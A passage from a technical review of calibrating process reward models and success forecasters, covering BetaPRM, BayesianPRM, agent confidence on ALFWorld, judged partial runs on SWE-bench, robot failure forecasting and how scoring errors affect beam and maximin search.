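With μ = 0.75, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.19, and a concentration of 100 gives 0.04.

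For each prefix, the training data include the number of successes in 16 rollouts. An ordinary PRM treats 12 successes as a target of exactly 0.75. BetaPRM instead maximises the probability of the observed count. It assumes that the prefix's success probability comes from the Beta distribution and that each of the 16 rollouts succeeds with that probability. The loss therefore separates rollout noise from real differences between similar-looking prefixes, which quantile regression on observed shares does not. If every such prefix had a success probability of 0.5, the loss would be lowest with the Beta distribution's concentration as high as possible.

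A second term in the loss penalises a high concentration when μ differs from the observed share. Removing this term lowered accuracy by about 1 point. But with 16 rollouts and a true probability of 0.5, the observed share differs from the true probability by 0.10 on average, so the term also lowers the concentration when μ equals the true probability.

#### Adaptive computation

A system can use BetaPRM's uncertainty to determine when to stop generating solutions. Adaptive Computation Allocation starts with four solutions and scores each by its average μ minus half its average σ. It then lowers the top score and raises the others, each by 0.3 times that solution's average σ, and stops if the top solution still leads.

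Otherwise, the system picks the strongest rival, allowing for uncertainty, and cuts it off at the first step where μ − σ falls below 0.3. If no step does, it cuts at the most uncertain step. It then writes four new continuations from that point and checks again, up to a total of 16.

This saved 16.76% to 33.57% of tokens with one backbone (the base model of the PRM) and 19.39% to 33.00% with another, compared with always writing 16 solutions. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2 points on all four benchmarks of questions with images. On MathVerse, where the saving was largest, token use fell from 17.9 million to 11.9 million and accuracy rose from 44.5% to 45.6%. Without early stopping, the savings were smaller and accuracy was the same as or lower than with 16 solutions.

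Another test replaced BetaPRM with an ordinary PRM. Ignoring uncertainty used fewer tokens than BetaPRM but reduced accuracy, for example from 26.0% to 21.4% on MathVision. Using √(μ(1 − μ)) in place of learned uncertainty gave 22.4% and used more tokens than BetaPRM. Both alternatives change the PRM as well as the uncertainty estimate, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from κ. Running the procedure with BetaPRM's μ but without κ would have shown this.

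The paper reports no Brier score or ECE, so its results show better selection and stopping but not better calibration.

### The methods side by side

Qiao and colleagues measured calibration for several of these methods, including their own, BayesianPRM. All used the same backbone, InternVL3-8B, which also wrote the solutions and completed the prefixes. The results are averages over four benchmarks, with up to 1,000 prefixes from each and 16 rollouts per prefix. The methods in the lower part of the table used calibration labels from InternVL3-8B, while those in the upper part used labels from an older model family.

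| Method | Labels from the generator? | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | no | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | no | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | no | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.5% |
| Temperature scaling | yes | 0.260 | 0.290 | 54.5% |
| Isotonic regression | yes | 0.237 | 0.280 | 55.1% |
| Histogram binning | yes | 0.279 | 0.297 | 54.4% |
| Quantile regression | yes | 0.167 | 0.187 | 56.0% |
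| BayesianPRM | yes | 0.123 | 0.126 | 56.8% |

BetaPRM chose slightly better answers than the ordinary PRM but was slightly worse calibrated, and the calibration result was similar with a second generator. A competing team ran this comparison, but with BetaPRM's published code. The three rescaling methods did worse than the ordinary PRM, which had the advantage of being trained on all the data rather than 80%. A correction fitted to the training problems may also have been wrong for the benchmarks.

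BayesianPRM attaches 20 small scoring networks to one language model. Another network learns how to weight them for each prefix, based on how well they predict rollout counts. The method then favours lower scores by multiplying each weight by e^(−score/0.05). If two equally weighted networks give 0.9 and 0.6, the second ends up with about 400 times the weight of the first, and the combined score is 0.60.

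This downward shift works when scores are too high, but it doesn't account for which generator is being used. If that generator is stronger than the one used to produce the training labels, the shift could make the scores too low. Qiao and colleagues found that the best strength of the shift varied between benchmarks.

### What remains uncorrected

The two BayesianPRM rows suggest how much a change of generator matters. They differ mainly in whose rollouts the final stage of training used, and labels from the right generator lowered the ECE from 0.186 to 0.126. A developer who replaces the generator would have to collect such labels again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with reward models, whose calibration goes out of date as training changes the model they score. A PRM could instead receive information about the generator, such as its success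 rate on a few reference problems, but none of these methods does that.

Calibration in new domains is largely untested. The experiments cover mathematics and questions about images, and Park and colleagues leave code and agents to future work. Calibration is already difficult on harder problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated a language model that judges finished answers, which are already right or wrong, so no continuation policy is involved. On training problems that the generator mostly failed, the judge still gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were.

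That judge needed only about a hundred labelled answers to reach its best quality on fixed benchmarks, because the correction has just two parameters. Calibrating a PRM with Park and colleagues' method requires far more resources. With 500 problems, eight solutions per problem, 20 steps per solution and eight rollouts per step, it takes 640,000 completions for each generator, although completions from late steps are short.

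Labelling each prefix with the result of its own solution would need only the 4,000 original solutions. Those labels are enough to train a forecast of the average result, but not to learn the uncertainty around it. The 10% quantile of a result that is either 0 or 1 is 0 unless success is at least 90% likely. BetaPRM has the same limitation, because with one rollout per prefix the probability of success is μ for any κ, so these labels can't be used to learn κ.

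## What is different about agent trajectories?

An agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or moving a robot arm, and sees what happens before choosing the next. Recalibrating a process reward model can take hundreds of thousands of completions from the middle of solutions, which is rarely practical with agents. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attempt by the model Nemotron 3 Ultra to fix a software bug uses about 3.15 million tokens, counting the text it rereads at every step. Running eight completions from each step of a 50-step attempt, with each completion using half as many tokens on average, would take about 630 million tokens for a single bug.

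Restarting from the middle may also be impossible. A developer can copy a partial solution or a sandboxed computer, but cannot reverse actions such as an agent sending an email or a robot knocking over a cup. Most agent data therefore contain one outcome per run, shared by all its steps, which makes the effective sample size much smaller than the number of steps. The environment also becomes part of the continuation policy, so if a website changes or a tool starts to fail, the old success probabilities may be wrong even though the agent is the same.

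A correct step is also harder to define. Many sequences of actions can complete a task, and an action can be sound without changing the chance of success. If an agent was almost certain to open a certain file next, a coherent forecast of success hardly changes when it does.

### Foresight, depth and difficulty

One way to get a forecast at every step is to ask the agent. Hathidara had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write, next to each action, the probability that the whole run would succeed. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Training rewarded each stated confidence c with one minus its Brier score, 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Hathidara trained four variants, each with an extra term to stop the confidences from bunching at 0 and 1 or around a single value.

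AUROC over all steps can be high because failed runs last longer, even if the agent cannot predict failure. Only 20% of the untrained agent's runs succeeded, and those runs contained only 5.7% of its steps, so failed runs were about four times as long on average. Late steps therefore came almost entirely from failures. A rule that scores earlier steps higher had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's stated confidence. Forecasts can reasonably use the step count, since a run that has reached step 30 is more likely to fail, so stated confidence is useful only for what it adds to that count.

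Task difficulty causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent always estimates its chance of success at 0.8 on an easy task, where three of four attempts succeed, and at 0.2 on a hard one, where one of four does. If all attempts are equally long, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, even though the estimates don't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

Hathidara separates these effects with four versions of the AUROC. The pooled version compares all steps. The between-task version replaces each confidence with the task's average, so it measures only how well the agent ranks tasks. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and the depth-matched version also requires the same step number. Using only the first three steps also removes most of the effect of depth, and the step-counting rule's AUROC then falls to 0.50.

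| Comparison on ALFWorld | Untrained | Trained, four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within tasks, same step number, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Training mostly helped the agent recognise hard tasks sooner. In a small test where the untrained agent always chose its most probable output, it gave an estimate of exactly 50% at the first step of every task. After training, the pooled AUROC at the first step was 0.64 to 0.70. Hathidara had chosen the within-task measure in advance as the criterion for success, and no variant met it. However, the within-task test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training.

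On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the within-task AUROC for the first three steps improved by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a comparison. But across all the tasks with mixed results, the AUROC after training was only 0.506, which is practically chance. A control agent, rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format but not for accuracy, scored 0.517.

The calibration results overstate how much the forecasts improved. On ALFWorld, the ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, largely because the agents learned to forecast a low chance of success. The trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, while a constant forecast of a 5.7% chance of success would score 0.054. In the first three steps, they scored 0.137 to 0.157, while a constant forecast would score about 0.16.

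The forecasts still have some practical value. Training raised the success rate among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But it made no difference for choosing whole tasks. Keeping the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps gave a success rate of 35% to 36% either way.

### Comparing partial runs of the same task

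Yao and colleagues' method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), uses a language model to judge partial runs without asking it for probabilities. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests that determine whether a fix works.

The agent first makes eight runs of 20 steps each. The judge reads them together and writes criteria for this problem at this stage, such as whether the agent has found the cause of the bug or checked its edit. It marks each run on each criterion, and the run's score is the weighted average of its marks. The system then extends the best runs by another 20 steps and repeats the process until it reaches a set limit. The agent then finishes the selected run. The judge can also consult lessons from other problems where it had ranked runs poorly. More than half of these lessons came from the same code repository as the problem at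 hand, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar code.

| How the final run is chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra: solved | Tokens per problem | Qwen 3.6 27B: solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 3.2M | 64.5% | 0.6M |
| Trained critic, after 20 steps | 57.8% | 3.9M | 64.2% | 1.6M |
| Judge with criteria, complete runs | 63.4% | 26.0M | 69.4% | 5.4M |
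| CER, after 20 steps | 64.8% | 4.0M | 68.6% | 1.9M |
| CER, after 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.1M | 71.4% | 5.0M |
| Perfect choice among eight complete runs | 76.2% | 25.2M | 78.6% | 5.1M |

With Nemotron, the judge did about as well from the first 20 steps as a similar judge did from complete runs, while using about a sixth of the tokens. The trained critic, a value model that learned from other software runs with bootstrapped targets, did no better than chance. Yao and colleagues suggest that such critics are sensitive to changes in the agent or the software around it.

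The 60-step results are harder to interpret because CER also uses its budget to extend good runs, while the other methods choose among eight independent ones. Many runs had also ended by step 60. With Qwen, all eight were still unfinished on only 17 of the 500 problems. The standard error of each success rate is up to 2 percentage points, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a real difference.

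#### Does comparison remove the need for calibration?

Yao and colleagues argue that their scores need not be calibrated across tasks or stages. Suppose the judge's score for each run in a group is

score = V(prefix) + b

where b is the same for every run in the group. If three runs have true success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and b is 0.3, the scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Subtracting the group average gives −0.2, 0 and +0.2 in both cases. Choosing the best run requires only the right order, as in best-of-N selection.

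The algebra is correct, and an experiment by Yao and colleagues shows why they need it. They took one Nemotron run for each of the 500 problems and had the judge score it every 10 steps, without other runs for comparison. The average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the final outcomes had not changed. The log loss rose from 0.755 to 3.514. A constant forecast equal to the agent's success rate would have a log loss of about 0.68, so the judge's scores were worse than that constant as probabilities at both steps. The judge counts length as progress, but this error cancels when all the runs in a group have the same length.

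The argument still depends on b being the same for every run in the group. If the judge is too generous to runs with long, confident explanations, comparing them with shorter ones doesn't remove that bias. Yao and colleagues provide some evidence from a separate experiment that used similar scores to train an agent. Among 21,938 pairs of runs of the same task where one succeeded and the other failed, the judge had scored the successful run higher 60.9% of the time. Even a perfect forecaster would fall well short of 100%. If two runs have true success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and exactly one succeeds, it is the more likely one 70% of the time. The judge is therefore better than chance, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the shortfall is its own error.

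A bigger limitation is that group comparison cannot show when to give up. Three runs with success probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 have the same centred scores as three with 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. A system that uses only these scores would treat the two groups alike, although it should probably abandon the first and finish the second.

CER stops extending a run if the judge thinks it got worse over the latest 20 steps. This stopping rule compares a run with a shorter version of itself, so the argument about equal offsets doesn't apply. On a sample of 100 problems, removing the rule lowered Nemotron's average success rate by 1.5 points and raised Qwen's by 1.3, so it's unclear whether the rule helps.

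The early steps of a run may also contain little evidence of whether it will succeed. In runs by a smaller Qwen model, the median first edit came at step 22 and the first check of an edit at step 28. The share of relevant files that the agent had opened predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.61, even though this measure uses the correct solution to identify those files. However, Yao and colleagues observed that agents rarely abandon a wrong theory about a bug's cause, so failure is easier to predict once the theory is visible.

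### Forecasting whether a robot will succeed

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, do train a forecaster to give probabilities throughout a run. They work with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They measure the forecasts with a sequential Brier score, which is the ordinary Brier score calculated separately at each time t:

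BS(t) = E[ (Fₜ − Y)² ] = E[ (Fₜ − η(Fₜ))² ] + E[ η(Fₜ)(1 − η(Fₜ)) ]

Here Fₜ is the forecast at time t, and η(Fₜ) is the success rate among runs with that forecast at that time. The first term measures miscalibration. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know the forecast, and it is small when the forecasts separate successes from failures.

In the earlier example of 200 solutions, those with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 at the early stage succeeded 40% and 60% of the time, so the score is 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. At the late stage, they succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, so the score is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The late forecasts are more informative but no better calibrated.

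#### Why a confident action is not a likely success

A robot model already produces probabilities for its actions, but these can differ from its probability of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give a two-step example. The agent always chooses the correct first action, which earns the reward. It then chooses at random between two second actions, neither of which has any effect. Its action probability at the second step is 0.5, but success is certain. The same can happen when a robot moves with an empty gripper. If the people demonstrating the task opened and closed the gripper at random, the model will spread its probability across both actions, even though the choice doesn't affect the task.

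Experiments support this. For OpenVLA on simulated tasks left out of the forecaster's training, five simple summaries of the action probabilities had Brier scores of 0.27 to 0.39, all worse than the 0.25 of a constant forecast. But a small network trained on past outcomes to interpret the same probabilities scored 0.197. The action probabilities therefore contain information about success, but extracting it requires outcome data.

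#### How good are the trained forecasts?

The main method uses bootstrapped targets, and the final target is the outcome. The table shows Brier scores on tasks left out of training. The constant forecasts are calculated from each model's overall success rate. The forecasts in the next two columns come from a recurrent network, which takes the robot model's internal state as input and carries information from step to step. The forecasts in the last column use only action probabilities.

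| Robot model and tasks | Constant forecast | Trained on outcomes | Bootstrapped | Bootstrapped, action probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.197 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.141 |
| π0, simulation | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | – |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.192 |
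| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.228 |

Bootstrapped targets did better in five of the six comparisons with the recurrent network. Tuning may explain part of this, because Francis-Meretzki and colleagues chose settings that minimised the Brier score for the bootstrapped version and settings that maximised AUROC for the other. With a simpler network that has no memory, the two kinds of target performed about the same on most tasks.

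For UniVLA, which succeeds 91% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.91 is the harder baseline to beat. Both bootstrapped forecasters did slightly worse than it.

Run length is a problem here too. In the simulation, a successful run ends when the task is complete, while a failed one continues to a limit of 520 steps. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compare Brier scores at equal fractions of each run's final length, so the halfway point is always step 260 for a failed run and usually earlier for a successful one. A network could therefore score well by tracking elapsed time, without learning much about the robot. For AUROC, they avoid this problem by stopping the comparison at the length of the task's shortest run.

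The real robots provide cleaner evidence, because all runs of a task had the same length whether they succeeded or not. The bootstrapped forecaster beat the constant forecast on both, clearly on the WidowX arm and modestly on the Franka arm. (The Franka data contain equal numbers of successes and failures by design, so the forecasts may be miscalibrated for a robot that usually succeeds.)

#### A stopping rule with a guarantee

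Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also use the forecasts to decide when to stop a run. They set aside some successful runs and record how high the predicted probability of failure rises during each one. They then use conformal prediction to calculate a threshold for every time step. If new runs resemble the old ones, a successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α, where α is chosen in advance. With α = 0.1, the rule stops at most about one in ten of the runs that would have succeeded.

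The guarantee holds even if the forecasts are badly calibrated, but it covers only the successful runs. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time, and the rule stops 10% of the successful runs and half of the failing ones. Out of 100 runs, it stops 8 that would have succeeded and 10 that would have failed, so 44% of its alarms are false. With better forecasts, the rule would catch more failures for the same α.

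A forecaster also depends on new runs resembling the ones it was trained on. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a forecaster on OpenVLA's simulated runs and applied it to the same model on the WidowX arm. Its AUROC was 0.54, and its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get.

### A forecast made after the run

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) also predict whether an agent has succeeded, but only after the run ends. Their method calculates 48 features from the probabilities the language model assigned to its own tokens, including the average confidence in the first and last steps, how much confidence varied between steps, and the number of steps. A logistic regression then converts the features into a probability of success. This prediction can help decide whether to accept an answer or have someone check it,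 but it comes too late to save time or compute by stopping the run early.

The experiments covered eight sets of questions and tasks, most with 500 examples, and another language model marked the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the model's average token confidence in the last step had an ECE of 0.686. Temperature scaling, which cannot move a forecast across 0.5, lowered this to 0.436, and the version of the regression that selects its own features lowered it to 0.031. The AUROC rose only from 0.604 to 0.644, so the regression mainly corrected the forecasts for how rarely the agent is right.

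Results on new kinds of task were mixed. A regression trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, had an ECE of about 0.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Another, trained on seven of the datasets, had a lower ECE on the eighth, GAIA, than one trained on GAIA itself (0.118 compared with 0.142). GAIA consists of tasks for general-purpose assistants and is the closest of the eight to real agent work. But the Brier score on GAIA was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

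Zhang and colleagues suggest that a version for partial runs could give early warnings. They also offer a proof that the best possible forecast never gets worse as more of the run becomes available. This is true if the forecaster sees the whole prefix, but their proof assumes that the features of a short prefix can be recovered from those of a longer one, which is generally impossible when the features are averages and standard deviations. The proof also doesn't establish how good an early forecast would be.

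### Which estimate could justify stopping a run?

The answer depends on what happens next. Suppose the system can recognise success and will start the same task again if the current run fails. Let V be the current run's success probability and r its remaining cost, and let v₀ and C be the success probability and full cost of a new attempt. If attempts are independent, restarting costs C/v₀ on average before the first success. Continuing costs r now, and with probability 1 − V the system has to restart anyway. Continuing is therefore cheaper when

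r + (1 − V) × C/v₀ < C/v₀, which simplifies to V > v₀ × r/C

Halfway through a run, when r/C = 0.5, the system should restart only if V is below half of v₀. That threshold is 0.45 on an easy task with v₀ = 0.9 and 0.05 on a hard task with v₀ = 0.1. A run with a 20% chance of success is therefore worth abandoning on the easy task but worth finishing on the hard one, where the forecast is low only because the task is hard.

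If the alternative is to hand the task to a person or move on to another one, the level of the forecast matters most, and it has to mean the same thing on every task. The four methods differ in which of these decisions they could support:

| Estimate | Available during the run? | Best evidence | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | Yes | Ranks tasks well within three steps, but shows little sign of separating attempts | Handing over a task early |
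| Judge's scores within a group | Yes | Picks better runs than chance after 20 steps | Which of several parallel runs to continue |
| Robot success forecaster | Yes | Beats a constant forecast on two real robots | Stopping a run on a familiar robot and similar tasks |
| Features of the whole run | No | Improves calibration on question sets like those in training | Whether to accept a finished answer |

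The case for stopping a single run is strongest for the robot forecaster, because it outputs a probability and its stopping rule limits how many good runs are lost. That evidence covers 21 real-world tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects. For software agents, the results support dropping the weaker of several parallel runs, but not stopping a lone run because its score is low.

A more direct check would be to apply the first-crossing test from basketball to recorded runs that all continued to the end. This becomes harder once the stopping rule is in use, because nobody learns how the stopped runs would have ended. A simple remedy is to pick a random tenth of the runs that the rule would stop, let them continue, and count each one ten times when checking or retraining the forecaster.

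## What does miscalibration do to decoding?

Guided decoding uses the scores of prefixes to choose, reweight or discard continuations as it generates text. The harm from miscalibration depends on how a method uses these scores. Best-of-N selection and beam search use only their order. Methods that sample continuations in proportion to their value use the ratios between scores. Thresholds, stopping rules and sampling budgets depend on the absolute scores.

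Suppose two continuations have true success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows what three wrong pairs of scores still get right:

| Scores | Error | Order | Ratio | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | Both doubled | right | right | wrong |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Both raised by 0.2 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | A different error for each | wrong | wrong | wrong |

If a PRM were too optimistic by the same factor everywhere, beam search would be unaffected, but a system that used the scores to set its sampling budget would draw too few samples. Similarly, Park and colleagues' system wrote barely more than one solution per problem when it used an uncorrected PRM. Errors that differ between continuations can harm every method, and search makes them worse by selecting for high scores.

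### Choosing the top score

A continuation can get the top score because it is the best one or because the scorer overrates it. The more candidates a system compares, the more likely it is that at least one is greatly overrated. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak et al., 2026) analyses this effect in beam search. In the paper's model, one of n candidates is right and the rest are wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

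A normal error exceeds z standard deviations with a probability of very roughly e^(−z²/2). About one of the n − 1 wrong candidates will therefore have an error that large when

(n − 1) × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which gives z = √(2 ln(n − 1))

So the highest-scoring wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from luck. The right candidate gets no such bonus on average, because there is only one of it. The two scores are expected to be equal when the bonus equals Δ:

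σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) = Δ, which gives n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Dalal and colleagues treat this n as the largest useful number of candidates. In their experiments, a beam of width k writes k continuations of each of its k prefixes, so it compares k² candidates:

| Δ/σ | Limit on candidates | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Dalal and colleagues give two reasons why the limit is conservative. More than one candidate is often right, and a beam of width k loses the right prefix only when at least k wrong ones outscore it. The approximation also overstates the largest error when n is small. The largest of seven normal errors averages 1.35σ, while the formula gives 1.97σ. With exact values, the limit for Δ/σ = 2 would be nearly 30 candidates instead of 8.

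Search still beats random choice at this limit. With eight candidates and Δ/σ = 2, the right candidate has the top score 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Under these assumptions, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be right, so picking the top-scoring candidate never does worse than picking at random.

Search does harm when most of the highest-scoring candidate steps are wrong, which can happen if the scores of wrong steps vary more. Suppose half of all candidates are right and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right candidates, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Among candidates that score 1, 69% are right, but only 14% are right among those that score 4, and a wider search finds more of these.

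#### Perplexity against a process reward model

Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the language model that wrote it. The other was the Math-Shepherd PRM. The table shows the share of correct answers for a single sample (width 1) and for the widest beam:

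| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Searching by perplexity brought no real gain, while searching with the PRM gained 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. The standard errors range from 1 to 4 points, so the two declines under perplexity may be due to chance.

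The results fit the formula but don't test it, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. Their widest beam was four, which already took about a week of GPU time per subject and run, so the experiment doesn't show at what width the PRM's benefit would end.

They suggest that practitioners compare widths 1 and 2 on a small sample and check the gap between the top two scores. In high-school biology, that gap was below 0.1 in 44% of the selections by perplexity, so small errors could often have determined which candidate was chosen.

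#### Would calibration solve the problem?

Calibration would partly solve the problem of overestimating the highest-scoring candidate. If 90% of prefixes that score 0.9 succeed, and the candidates are independent, then 90% of the winning prefixes that score 0.9 also succeed. A score equal to the true value plus noise lacks this property, because high scores are too high on average. Pulling the scores towards their mean corrects that but doesn't change which candidate wins.

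Candidates for the same problem are not independent. If seven candidates score 0.2 and the eighth scores 0.9, the seven low scores are evidence that the problem is hard, so the 0.9 is probably too high. This can happen even if the scorer is calibrated over all problems.

### Dead ends and near-copies

A search makes many selections in a row, and one bad selection can lose the correct answer. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Since a model can nearly always start again, almost any prefix is viable by this definition, so "dead end" here means a prefix from which the model almost never recovers.

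Suppose a greedy search, which keeps only the top-scoring prefix, compares 2 viable prefixes with 14 dead ends. The viable prefixes' true values are higher by two standard deviations of the scoring error. There is a 25% chance that the scorer underrates both viable prefixes. Each dead end has a 2.3% chance of being overrated by at least two standard deviations, so there is a 28% chance that at least one of the 14 is. If both happen, the search keeps a dead end.

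The probability of that is 0.25 × 0.28 = 7%. The search can also fail in other ways, so its chance of failing at this step is at least 7%. If every step were like this one, at least 76% of 20-step searches would reach a dead end.

A beam fails only when dead ends take all its places, which is much rarer if the errors are independent. But several candidates may contain the same flawed argument, and a PRM that overrates it in one will probably overrate it in the others. Joo and Klabjan therefore propose maximin search, which chooses the set of prefixes with the highest value of

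total score − B × √(sum of similarities)

The similarity of two prefixes runs from 0 to 1 and is computed from the PRM's internal representations. The sum counts every pair twice and includes each prefix's similarity to itself, which is 1. If similar prefixes have similar errors, and B limits the size of those errors, the second term is the most the PRM could be overestimating the value of the whole set. The search therefore maximises the lowest value the set could have.

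Suppose three prefixes score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, and the search can keep two. The first two are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, while the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. With B = 0.2, the two options are worth

- first and second: 1.58 − 0.2 × √(2 + 2 × 0.95) = 1.185
- first and third: 1.50 − 0.2 × √(2 + 2 × 0.1) = 1.203

Maximin search keeps the first and third, where an ordinary beam search would keep the near-copies.

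Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small language models and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Here are some of the results:

| Language model and problems | Solutions (N) | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH-500 | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH-500 | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
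| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, GSM8K | 64 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 64 | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |

Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 comparisons across four problem sets, two models and two budgets. Most of the gains are small, and each accuracy on MATH-500 has a standard error of about 2 points. But the method needs no training and added only about 0.3% to the running time.

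Maximin search was also less affected by added noise. On 100 problems, random errors with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the accuracy of PRM beam search by 12.7% of its original value (about nine problems) and that of maximin search by 1.4% (about one problem).

The best B is hard to know in advance. Joo and Klabjan set it at each step based on how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution. They describe this method as a heuristic, not an estimate of the true error. With fixed values of B, accuracy on the 100 problems ranged from 71% to 78%, compared with 79% for the heuristic.

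### Does tree search beat best-of-N?

It did not in the broadest of these comparisons. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve 23 sets of mathematics problems with the help of the matching 7-billion-parameter PRM:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the PRM's last score | 72.7% |
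| Most common answer among 8 | 71.4% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8–71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0–48.1% |
| At least one of 8 correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search used more compute than best-of-N without performing better, though they were not significantly worse. Greedy and best-first search were significantly worse than best-of-N. The methods that rely most on scores for partial solutions did worst, while Monte Carlo tree search, which finishes solutions and uses only their final scores, performed fairly well.

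Cinquin and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the PRM's score is too small to justify another sample. Its accuracy was only 70.5% to 71.4%, so searching more thoroughly for high scores did not produce more correct answers.

Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix in the whole tree, so it needs scores that are comparable across prefixes of different lengths. A PRM that judges steps may score short prefixes higher because they have had fewer chances to go wrong, and the search would then keep returning to them. This could explain why best-first search finished fewer solutions than the other methods.

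The correlation between the PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues see this difference as a sign that the PRM assigns credit badly. But even a perfect forecaster's scores would be less informative earlier in a solution, so the difference alone doesn't show that the PRM is at fault.

These findings are compatible with the gains that Dalal and colleagues report from PRM beam search. Dalal and colleagues compared beam search with a single solution, while Cinquin and colleagues compared tree search with the best of eight.

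### Sampling in proportion to value

Sometimes the aim is not to find one high-scoring answer but to sample from all the successful answers a model might write, with their natural frequencies. Bayes' rule shows how to do this one token at a time:

P(token | prefix, success) = P(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

The last factor, V(prefix), is the same for every token. A system can therefore multiply each token's probability by the value of the extended prefix and rescale the products so they add up to 1. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.7 and leads to success 30% of the time, while another has a probability of 0.3 and leads to success 80% of the time. The products are 0.21 and 0.24, which rescale to new probabilities of 0.47 and 0.53.

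With exact values, this can even find better answers than beam search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. For sequences of 20 binary digits, a sequence that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. One that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

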